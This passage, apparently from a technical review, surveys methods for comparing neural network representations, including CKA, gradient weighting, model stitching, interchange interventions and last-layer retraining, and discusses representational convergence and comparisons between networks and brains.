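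Removing the input's structure can make the comparison worse, because later layers may use features that come from the input and ignore features that the network has amplified. Suppose the photographs in the two-pair example carry all four features at equal strength. The best-fitting multiple of the input's Gram matrix is then 2.5. For the layer (u, 3s), subtracting it leaves −1.5 for species, 6.5 for brightness and −2.5 for each of the other two features. Removing the negative parts leaves only brightness. Deconfounded CKA is therefore 1 for pair A and 0 for pair B, slightly further from the truth than before.

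Riemannian comparisons also use a Jacobian, but theirs runs from the input to the layer. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) measures how much a layer stretches small input changes in each direction. For each input, the method finds the directions in which one network's stretching is largest and smallest relative to the other's, and turns the ratio into a score. It treats a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up as identical, because distances along the sheet haven't changed. In the paper's experiments, it separated networks in the "rich" and "lazy" learning regimes that common measures had rated as very similar.

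This is useful for studying how a layer transforms its inputs, but it doesn't depend on the rest of the network. If u and s varied continuously, the layers (u, s) and (u, 3s) would have a similarity of only 1/3, even if neither readout used the second unit.

### Saturated outputs and large changes

The weights in Ḡ are based on small changes, which barely affect an output that is nearly certain. For a classifier with two classes, H is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided but only 0.000045 when the log-odds are 10 (p = 0.99995). If the network is that certain about 999 photographs and undecided about one, the undecided one contributes about 85 per cent of the total, assuming equal Jacobians, so the comparison depends mostly on what the network responds to in that photograph.

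The approximation can also miss a large effect of a feature. Suppose the log-odds of "cat" are 10u. Changing u from +1 to −1 turns a confident "cat" into a confident "dog", with a divergence of about 10, but the formula based on G predicts 0.009. Using class scores instead of probabilities avoids this failure because the scores change at a constant rate, but it also gives weight to score changes that barely affect the probabilities. ReLU units cause a similar problem inside the network, because a switched-off unit has a derivative of zero even if a larger change would switch it on.

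G also varies between inputs, and averaging hides the variation. If a network uses brightness only for indoor photographs, Ḡ still gives brightness some weight for outdoor ones. Giving each photograph its own weights has a different problem. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a photograph's activations at any layer by the Jacobian for that photograph gives exactly the network's class scores, so the comparison would again be of behaviour alone.

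For large changes, adding up the local effects along the path from one point to another gives a better estimate. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Geometry* on 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, each with 50 one-word variations. They compared how far each variation moved the message in the model's input space with how much it changed the model's predictions for the next word. For the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.21 with ordinary distance and 0.84 with distance weighted by G along the path.

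That is a big improvement, and it concerns real changes in wording, though at the input and not in a hidden layer. Cavanagh and colleagues caution that a direction that has no effect at one point may have an effect further along. A straight path may also pass through activations that no real input produces. To find the effect of replacing one input's activity with another's, a researcher can make the replacement, run the later layers and measure the change in the output directly.

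## Can networks be compared by putting one's activity into the other?

Two main methods put one network's activity into another and record how the second network responds. Model stitching replaces all the activity in a layer of the second network, while an interchange intervention replaces only part of it.

### Stitching a sender to a receiver

Stitching connects two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, whose weights stay frozen. The sender processes a photograph up to a chosen layer, producing activations h. A small map called the stitch converts these to Wh + b, which replaces the activations in a chosen layer of the receiver. The receiver's remaining layers then produce a label. Training adjusts only W and b, usually to get as many labels right as possible. The score is how much of the receiver's own accuracy the combined network keeps on new photographs.

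Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet with layers from other networks and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Without a stitching layer to connect the two parts, the hybrids got more than 99 per cent of photographs wrong. With a stitching layer, taking the first convolutional layer from a network trained on the same photographs left the error at AlexNet's own 43 per cent, and taking all five convolutional layers raised it to 50 per cent. A network trained to recognise places did equally well when only the first layer was taken from it, but the error rose to 65 per cent with all five. Early layers therefore seemed to be general-purpose and later ones more specialised.

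In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed stitching into a way of comparing networks. Their stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus the receiver's. They kept the stitch linear because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself. They also checked that an untrained sender gave a high penalty, especially at later layers.

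Layers could be swapped between networks trained from different random starts with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points in accuracy. The same was true of a network trained mostly without labels and one trained with them, even though CKA between their layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Stitching could also show that one layer was better than another, not just different. For example, layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

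Bansal and colleagues also argued that stitching ignores irrelevant features. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can give those units zero weight. Stitching also gives the right answer for both pairs in the two-network example. In pair A, (u, 3s) and (v, 3s), the first layer holds only the species u and the brightness s. No stitch can extract the setting v from it, so the hybrid does no better than guessing. In pair B, (u, 3s) and (u, 3t), both layers hold the species, so the hybrid labels every photograph correctly.

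But the stitch can draw on anything in the sender's layer, including features that the sender doesn't use. Suppose two networks share the layer (u, 10s), but one outputs the species and the other outputs the brightness. Their outputs are unrelated, yet a stitch that changes nothing lets either network's layer drive the other's readout perfectly. Stitching in both directions, as a functional comparison requires, therefore doesn't detect the difference. Stitching excludes the receiver's unused features from the comparison but not the sender's.

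### What a stitch needs from the sender

A stitch can succeed even when the sender's layer holds nothing that the receiver normally uses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One classifier had learned to use the digit's shape, because the colours in its training images were random, and another had learned to use colour, because the digits in its images were random. They stitched the colour network into the shape network using images in which each digit always had its own colour. The hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

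Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, stitched it into a classifier of grey digits, and used only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The hybrid classified every patch correctly at every layer. The digit classifier itself was 99 per cent accurate on digits.

They then replaced the sender's activations with random clusters. For each class they drew a random vector and added noise around it, then fed the resulting clusters through a stitch into trained networks. In the digit classifier, the clusters worked as well as real activations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was about 5 per cent at the earliest layer, 97 per cent before the third block and 100 per cent from the fourth onwards. The network's accuracy on real photographs was 76 per cent.

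It is easy to see why this works. Suppose a sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres m₁ to m₁₀, and let r₁ to r₁₀ be any activations that the receiver labels as classes 1 to 10. If the centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in a wide layer almost always are, there is a matrix W for which

Wmₖ = rₖ for every k.

A photograph in cluster k has activations mₖ + e, where e is small, and the stitch turns them into rₖ + We. The receiver gives the label k unless We pushes the result across a boundary. It makes no difference what produced the clusters. (In a convolutional network the stitch has less freedom, because it applies the same W at every position in the image.)

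W could equally send cluster 7 to r₈. Smith and colleagues also did this, by stitching a digit classifier to itself so that it classified 7s as 8s. The stitching worked well in the later layers. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters wide enough to overlap, as expected from the argument.

A successful stitch shows that the sender's layer separates the classes in a form that a linear map can pass on to the receiver. It doesn't show that the two networks separate the classes by the same features. Some striking results show even less. In one, an ImageNet network's activity in response to photographs was fed into a birdsong classifier, which then classified the photographs with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with its usual 78 per cent on birdsong. The stitch was at the last layer, where only a linear readout remains, so it was close to being a new classifier. With the stitch at the first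 block, accuracy was 15 per cent.

A failed substitution is also hard to interpret. A network trained on photographs with misleading textures could not replace the ImageNet network's layers. The best hybrid reached 49 per cent, against 76 for the receiver. Smith and colleagues suspect that this sender separated its classes less well. Training may also have missed a good linear map.

### Keeping the receiver's activity normal

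In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could stitch even a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but still led to the right answers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found good evidence that stitching gives the receiving network activations unlike its normal ones. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell the receiver's normal activations from unfamiliar ones, and in most cases it could separate the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly. They also stitched networks to themselves, where each layer should be its own best match. Stitching accuracy was highest for the matching layer in only 64 per cent of cases for ResNets and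 24 per cent for vision transformers, while CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance identified it every time. The comparison is a little harsh, because most of the stitched ResNets were close to full accuracy and tiny differences could decide which layer came first. Still, a measure that rates distant layers as equally similar isn't much use for finding where two networks agree.

The proposed remedy, direct matching, ignores the labels and chooses W and b by least squares, so that the stitched activations are as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same photograph. It passed the self-stitching test every time, and when its hybrids were accurate, the detector classified their activations as normal. Between different ResNets, however, hybrid accuracy identified the corresponding layer in only 66 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for CKA.

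Direct matching can be scored by the distance that remains after matching or by the receiver's accuracy, and unused features affect these scores differently. In pair B, the closest that a stitch from (u, 3s) can come to (u, 3t) is (u, 0), which misses 90 per cent of the variance. The distance score is therefore poor, but the accuracy score is perfect because the receiver still gets every species right. Both scores are perfect for two networks that share the layer (u, 10s) but have different outputs, so direct matching does not account for the sender's unused features.

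Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, respond to Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks. For every training image, they start from random noise and construct a second image that gives nearly the same activations in the sender's layer. They train the stitch on these constructed images, with the receiver's own response to each as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. If the sender has discarded an object's shape, the constructed image need not contain that shape. The receiver will then respond to it differently than to the original, and the stitch will learn to produce that different response.

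The method worked as intended on a sender that had learned to rely on coloured pixels planted in its training photographs. The hybrid agreed well with the receiver in the deep layers under ordinary stitching, but agreement fell to chance under the new method. Agreement also fell somewhat for networks that differed only in their random initialization, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for judging how far it should fall. Because the constructed images preserve everything in the sender's layer, the method detects information that the sender has discarded, but not information that it keeps and never uses.

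### Exchanging only the part in use

To exclude the unused features on both sides, a researcher has to find the used part of each layer and exchange only that. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this by learning one rotation for each network. The rotation turns the layer so that everything the network uses lies along the first few coordinates and everything else lies along the rest. An interchange intervention then takes the first few coordinates from one network, keeps the remaining coordinates of the other, and rotates the result back:

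h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂].

Here h₁ holds the receiving network's activations for one input, and h₂ holds the other network's activations for another input. Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations, each of which can also rescale its layer by a constant. I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the others to zero. The receiving network continues from h₁′. If the layers differ in width, the narrower one is padded with zeros.

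The readout of the pet-sorting layer adds the units s + p and s − p, where s is the species and p the position. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives the coordinates √2 s and √2 p. The other network has one unit, c = s, which Q₂ multiplies by √2. Suppose the first network's input is a cat at the left edge, so its activations are (0, 2) and its rotated coordinates are (√2, −√2). The second network's input is a dog, which gives −√2. Replacing the first network's first coordinate with this value gives (−√2, −√2), which rotates back to (−2, 0). These are the first network's activations for a dog at the left edge, so its output changes from cat to dog.

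The right rotations aren't known in advance, so Grant trains them while both networks stay frozen. Training favors rotations that make the receiving network behave, after an exchange, as the source network did. It includes exchanges in both directions between the networks, and exchanges between two inputs to the same network, which help the rotation separate what each network uses from what it doesn't. The score is the accuracy on new exchanges in the worst-performing direction.

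The table applies this to the small examples. An exchange counts as correct if the receiving network gives the same answer it would give to the source photograph.

| Layers | Outputs | CKA | Stitching | Exchange of the used dimension between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 3s) and (v, 3s), pair A | Species; setting | 0.99 | Half right | Half right |
| (u, 3s) and (u, 3t), pair B | Species; species | 0.01 | All right | All right |
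| (u, 10s) in both | Species; brightness | 1 | All right | Half right |

The result depends on how many coordinates are exchanged and how the right answer is defined. If the last pair exchanges both dimensions, the whole representation is exchanged, so the method becomes a form of stitching and the score is perfect again. If an exchange only has to make the receiver repeat the source network's output, pair A passes, because a signal of +1 for "cat" works just as well as +1 for "indoors". The two definitions of the right answer agree when both networks do the same task correctly.

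### Counting networks and language models

Grant tested the method mainly on networks that count. Each network read up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Some were recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one step to the next, and others were small transformers, which can look back at every earlier symbol. All were almost perfectly accurate.

Exchanging activity between two recurrent networks transferred the count. Exchanges between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, even though CKA and RSA gave their hidden states high similarity scores. Earlier work had shown the reason: the transformer recounts the symbols at every step, so changing its state at one step does not change its count at the next. The two networks' states therefore have similar geometry but different roles, a difference that CKA and RSA do not detect. Because this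 difference was known beforehand, the result is a fair test of the exchange method. But the low exchange score reflects how each network carries the count through time, and the two may still hold similar information at any single step.

RSA also erred in the other direction, rating the input layers of two recurrent networks as rather dissimilar even though exchanging activity between them worked well. The rank correlation was part of the cause, since using a Pearson correlation instead brought the score close to its maximum.

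Grant then limited how many dimensions could pass between two recurrent networks. Stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, which passes only two dimensions, while exchanges needed about four. A stitch overwrites the receiver's whole state, so it only has to supply one workable pattern for each count. An exchange replaces only part of the state, and if the rest still carries the old count, it can interfere with the new one. The exchanged part therefore has to include everything about the count that the network uses. This makes four the better estimate of how many dimensions of the layer are in use, although two seem to be enough to drive it.

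The method can also compare a single variable in networks that do different tasks. Some of the recurrent networks had to give the remainder of a count after division by 4, and others had to round the count to a multiple of 3. Part of each network's state behaved like a single number, but these parts were not fully interchangeable across tasks.

The largest test used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Grant fine-tuned three copies on toxic text and three on nontoxic text, then measured how well exchanging activity between two copies made one continue with the words the other had generated. Toxic models matched each other better than they matched nontoxic ones, but nontoxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones. The score is therefore an unreliable way to screen an unknown model. A poor match with a known nontoxic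 model would be little evidence of toxicity, although an unusually good match with a toxic one might justify a closer look.

### States that a network never visits

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from one point on the edge and the second from another can give a point √2 r from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that activity departed from normal under three common intervention methods.

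Departures that lie entirely in the null space of the later layers do not affect the output. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one example, Grant and colleagues took an input of class B and added the average difference between classes A and B. The network answered A, but through a unit that no natural input activates. In an extended version, the same altered state also made the network more likely to give a third answer, C. A separate context signal triggered C at 0.75, whereas natural inputs would have needed a signal above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weaker context signals would have missed this effect.

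Dormant units can also give an exchange a perfect score even when it misses the feature the network uses. Consider a layer (u, u, 0) with readout weights 1, 0 and 2. The network uses the first unit, the second is a spare copy, and the third is always zero on real inputs. A dog's activations are (−1, −1, 0) and a cat's are (1, 1, 0). Suppose we exchange only the direction halfway between the second and third units. With the cat's value along that direction, the dog's activations become (−1, 0, 1), and the output is −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct for a cat. The reverse exchange also works, so the score is perfect, yet the unit the network uses never changed. Grant accepts that Model Alignment Search can't guarantee the removal of all such extraneous activity, and relies on keeping the exchanged part small. But the exchanged part in this example has only one dimension, so keeping it small is not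 enough by itself.

The proposed remedy is a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. For each exchange, the researcher finds natural activations that already have the values the exchange is meant to produce, and takes one of them, or their average, as a target c. Training then adds

½‖h′ − c‖² − ½cos(h′, c),

where h′ is the state after the exchange and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. In the three-unit example, the target for a cat is (1, 1, 0). The misleading exchange gives (−1, 0, 1), which is far away. Exchanging the direction halfway between the first and second units gives (1, 1, 0) exactly, so training would prefer it.

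Grant and colleagues applied the penalty to interventions on a 7-billion-parameter language model. At low strengths, it brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. They then tested a modified penalty that compares only the exchanged coordinates on a small artificial classifier. The distance between altered and natural states along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignment transferred better to classes it had not been trained on.

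Neither version fully solves the problem. The original penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike. In the three-unit example, exchanging only the first unit gives (1, −1, 0), which produces the right output by the right route but is still penalised because the spare copy no longer matches. Training then favours a direction that includes the spare copy, which brings some unused content back into the comparison. The modified penalty avoids this but would miss the dormant unit, because the exchanged coordinate has a natural value in either case. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. They recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

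### Costs, and what can be done with a brain

These methods also take more work than computing a score such as CKA, which needs only two tables of activations. A stitch needs access to the later layers and separate training for each pair of layers. One results table in Balogh and Jelasity's study required 22,880 stitches, and the whole project used more than a year and a half of GPU time. Model Alignment Search needs fewer maps because it learns one rotation for each network instead of one stitch for each ordered pair. For ten networks, that means 10 rotations rather than 90 stitches. Grant tested only two networks at a time, so it is unknown whether a single rotation works well across that many comparisons.

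This is harder to do with brains, because researchers can often record neurons' activity but can rarely set it to chosen values. Grant simulated this limitation with two recurrent networks, treating one as record-only. Rotations trained only on the other network's behaviour worked poorly when used to put activity into the recorded network. Adding the counterfactual latent loss, which needs only recordings, worked better than ordinary stitching or a rotation fitted directly to the recorded activity.

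Grant could check this only because the "recorded" network could also be manipulated. The same check in a real brain would require stimulating neurons, for instance with optogenetics, which controls them with light. The loss could still reduce the stimulation needed, since researchers could learn the rotations from recordings and stimulate only for the final test.

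## When should features that a network does not use still count?

Weighted scores and exchanges are both meant to leave unused features out of the comparison. But whether a feature is unused depends on the network's current readout and on a particular set of inputs. An engineer may later fit a new readout or fine-tune the network, or the network may receive inputs unlike its training data. Two networks that behave alike today could then behave differently because of features that neither used before.

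### Fitting a new readout

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training photographs. The researchers therefore looked at worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

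One network was trained on a version of the dataset with no exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test photographs but 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey got 95.5 per cent. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its output when the two conflicted.

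Kirichenko and colleagues then froze every layer except the last and fitted a new linear readout on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. They did this for networks trained on four standard data sets, with the following results.

| Data set and task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before and after | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
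| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on most inputs. The worst groups improved about as much as they do with the best methods that retrain the whole network.

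These networks had some prior training on general images or text, and the Waterbirds network still responded somewhat to the bird. A harsher test used small networks trained from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed an easy digit, 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder picture. In training, both halves always indicated the same label. When the halves conflicted, worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent, because the networks followed the easy digit. Still, a decoder fitted to the last convolutional layer could identify the harder picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. The decoder was less accurate for cars and trucks, unless the halves had conflicted in at least 1 per cent of the training images.

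Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer on held-out data brought no improvement when those data had the same mix of groups as the training set. Two methods that appeared to work without balancing the groups turned out to balance them indirectly. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that held-out examples help because the network has not squeezed their activations into tight clusters, as it might have done with the training examples. A new readout therefore needs both a layer that contains the right feature and data that distinguish that feature from the shortcut.

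The feature may also be only partly present. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the readout of an ImageNet classifier on images with natural textures removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4 per cent. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance* (2026) notes that a decision in favour of texture doesn't mean that shape information is absent from the intermediate layers.

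### Which unused features matter

Retraining the readout leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so CKA, Procrustes and CCA would all give a perfect match between the CelebA network before and after retraining. That result is right as a measure of what the layer could support, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the network's treatment of blond men has changed.

But a score that counts every feature in a layer may not be a good guide to what a new readout could do. Suppose two bird classifiers both classify by the background, b. One has the layer (3b, x), where x is the type of bird, and the other has (3b, w), where w is the weather. All three features are independent in the test photographs and take the values +1 and −1 equally often. CKA between the layers is 0.99, as for pair A, and the gradient-weighted version is exactly 1. Yet a new readout could identify every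 bird from the first layer but could only guess from the second. A researcher would have to try decoding x from each layer to find this difference.

Small language models with similar representations can generalise differently. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. They trained three models at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units. All the models became almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but they performed differently on strings with deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

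The researchers compared the models' second-layer attention keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier symbols a transformer draws on. These vectors encode nesting depth, which the models appear to use to find the matching bracket. Wider models had more similar keys and queries, as measured by CKA, but made the same prediction less often on unfamiliar strings. Part of the rise in CKA could be spurious, because chance similarity grows with width and the paper reports no correction for it. This problem does not affect the fall in agreement, which was measured by counting matching predictions.

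These vectors seem central to the task, so it is hard to blame the mismatch on the researchers having picked an irrelevant part of the network. On the deeper strings, the similarity of the second layer's feed-forward output most closely followed the changes in prediction agreement during training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this stage may matter more for unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is only a resemblance between curves, and an exchange of activity would be a better test. Still, one argument for counting unused features is that a broad comparison of representations can help predict differences under new conditions, and this result weakens that argument because the comparison was misleading here.

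### Do models converge on the same computation?

The case for leaving out unused features is strongest when someone claims that two networks compute in the same way. If both identify an animal by its shape, for example, altering the shape signal inside either one should change its answer. Finding shape information in a layer of each network does not establish this, and finding a feature that neither network uses is irrelevant. A high similarity score is not enough either, because Hayne and colleagues found that such scores track what a decoder could extract more closely than what the network does with that information.

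This matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching text to language models, and found that more capable models had more similar representations. In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. As described earlier, correcting for chance weakened the trend in global scores but not in shared nearest neighbours. Further tests showed that the distances between those neighbours did not match across models. The same pattern appeared with large video models. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original because representations with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

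Both hypotheses concern how models arrange their inputs, so evidence for either does not show what the models do with that arrangement. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) offers one way to connect the arrangement to its use. It studies artificial languages that share their higher-level grammatical rules but differ in the lower-level ones. For such languages, an algorithm called belief propagation predicts the next word as well as possible. The theory assumes that successive layers of a network encode successive steps of this algorithm in linear form. If so, networks have similar representations because they perform similar steps, and later layers would use what the representations share. The theory's predictions of similarity scores roughly agree with measurements on pretrained language models. This agreement is encouraging but only indirect evidence that the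 layers encode the algorithm's steps, which researchers could test by intervening on those steps.

How much models agree also depends on the scale of the comparison. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs. On ordinary web text, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues finding the more robust evidence in neighbourhoods, because they tested whether agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla measured how strong it is at each scale. The scores also differ because counting shared neighbours only requires two models to agree on which inputs are close, whereas the weighted RSA also compares how the distances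 between those inputs rank. Distances within a small neighbourhood tend to be similar, so slight disagreements can change their order and lower the correlation a lot.

### Dogs, cars and shared categories

Vision models can get high similarity scores simply because most of them separate the same broad categories. Suppose two layers represent each photograph as (3c, x) and (3c, y), where c is +1 for a dog and −1 for a car, and x and y are unrelated details of the photograph. CKA is 0.99 on a set containing both dogs and cars, but it falls to 0 on dogs alone, because c is then constant and subtracting the average removes it.

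*Dogs aren't Cars* reports this effect in real vision models. When the images cover many categories, CKA mostly reflects the category structure that the models share. Restricting the images to dog breeds reveals differences in how architectures represent individual images. The paper came out of a 2026 challenge at the Re-Align workshop, in which entrants looked for the 20 models that agreed most under CKA and the 1,000 images on which models agreed least.

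The winning set of models scored 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the baseline. In Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the entrants report that they had expected vision transformers to win, but the best set consisted of small convolutional networks. They suggest that these networks' limited capacity forces them into similar solutions. This is plausible, though the contest did not vary capacity while holding other things fixed. If they are right, models can be highly similar because their capacity is limited, rather than because they share a detailed representation of the world.

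Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026) reports that the winning images brought CKA down to about 0.45. That figure reflects both the narrow subject matter and the entrants' long computer search for images that would lower the score. Some category structure remained, because dog breeds are separate classes in ImageNet.

These classifiers do use category, so the high scores on mixed images reflect a function that the models share, but those scores don't show that the models agree about everything else. Category structure also doesn't explain every similarity. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined whether models with more widely shared features were better at predicting brain activity and human judgements. Across 162 models, adjusting for how closely a model's features followed categories weakened the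 link with human judgements but left the link with activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, almost unchanged. However, the adjustment used averages for whole models, and 12 images per category were too few to measure agreement within a category.

Narrowing the inputs has had less effect on language models. Wu and Khosla found an average RSA score of 0.48 across varied sentences and 0.50 among sentences that all meant the same thing. The score fell much lower, to 0.33, only for sentences with the same grammatical form. In vision, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) found that the link between similarity and performance also depends on the images. The similarity of two models correlated strongly with the difference in their performance on data sets from a single domain.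 The correlation varied widely for data sets that mixed domains and was consistently low for specialised ones. A claim of convergence therefore needs to specify the inputs as well as the measure.

### Likeness to brains

Researchers usually cannot tell which features a brain leaves unused. They rarely know how later areas read out a given population of neurons, and one area may serve many kinds of behaviour. A feature that is irrelevant to naming an object might help an animal reach for it. This is a good reason to compare all the features an area makes available, but doing so also makes it easy to mistake similar activity for a similar mechanism.

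In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten classes, then trained others on copies of the photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. The second group came to rely entirely on the pixel, and their accuracy fell from almost perfect to close to chance when it was absent.

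In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for classes that the ordinary network represented as similar, and far apart for classes that it represented as different. On images containing the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the pixel network was then about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, and it was also low on images without the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, because one feature reproduces the geometry of another, and they call the dependence on test images a modulation effect.

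They repeated the experiment with recordings from the IT cortex of macaques, using 3,200 images in eight categories and a small white patch in place of the pixel. Networks that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' activity as well as a network pretrained on ImageNet. The main comparison used only the 28 average distances between the eight categories, and so few distances are easier to imitate, but the full set of images gave qualitatively similar results.

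Natural features could also be arranged like this. In the last experiment, which used human IT data, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to an obvious hierarchy: animate things were near one another and away from inanimate ones, and faces were near other faces. Networks trained with these pixels matched the human data as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it less well. Many natural features, such as colour or texture, could follow the same hierarchy, because cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in most respects.

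In the monkey and human comparisons, the brain recordings were made while the subjects viewed the original images, so they never saw the patches or pixels. The experiments show that a network using an entirely different feature can get a brain-like score but, as Dujmović and colleagues say, not that this explains the scores in published studies. They recommend testing on a wider range of images and running controlled experiments that vary the suspected features separately.

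The corrections discussed so far would not remove the mimic effect. The pixel network uses the pixel and the ordinary network uses the content of the photograph, so unused features don't explain the high scores. Weighting each layer by what its outputs respond to would keep both features and their similar geometry. Exchanging activity between the networks could also succeed if both represent the classes in interchangeable form. Changing the images would separate the two networks, for example by removing the pixel or moving it to the position for another class. This is useful for neuroscience because researchers can nearly always change what an animal sees, even when they can't change the activity of its neurons.

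### Matching the measure to the purpose

Whether an unused feature should count depends on what someone intends to do with the comparison.

| Purpose | Should unused features count? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a new task | Yes, if the new task may need them | A decoder for the new task; regression if the task is not yet known |
| Explanation of mechanism | No | Interchange interventions, with changed inputs to identify the feature |
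| Detection of changed behaviour | Not in the first instance | Outputs compared input by input, including unfamiliar inputs; then gradient-weighted scores to locate the change |
| Brain modelling | Yes for the information available; no for mechanism | Regression and geometric scores on varied stimuli; controlled stimuli for mechanism |

For transfer, the decoder's data should separate the wanted feature from any shortcut, as Hill and colleagues showed experimentally. For an unknown task, regression is the better choice because it is asymmetric and can show which layer contains more and is therefore safer to build on. But R² weights features by their variance, so a researcher should check the fit for weak directions separately. In the bird example, the second layer predicts 90 per cent of the variance in the first but lacks the only feature the new task needs.

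Someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour should start with the outputs, since retraining the last layer can transform them without affecting any hidden layer. If the outputs match on every available test but a hidden layer has changed a great deal, the change may be harmless, or it may affect the outputs on inputs that nobody has tried. A low similarity score for that layer's activations is then a reason to test more widely, particularly on inputs where the two versions' activations differ most.

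Williams explains in The Transmitter that, in brain modelling, a high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means that the two organise that information in the same way. Williams recommends reporting several measures and warns against ranking models on a single leaderboard.

Researchers can also test whether their procedure picks out the right model when they already know which one it is. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* did this with 20 vision models fitted to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Each model generated artificial judgements, and the researchers fitted all 20 models to them to see whether the one that had generated them fitted best. As the paper's subtitle indicates, the best-fitting model isn't always the right one. The same test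 would work for a similarity score. Researchers would treat one network as the brain, record only as many of its units as an electrode array would, and see whether the score identifies another network that uses the same features.
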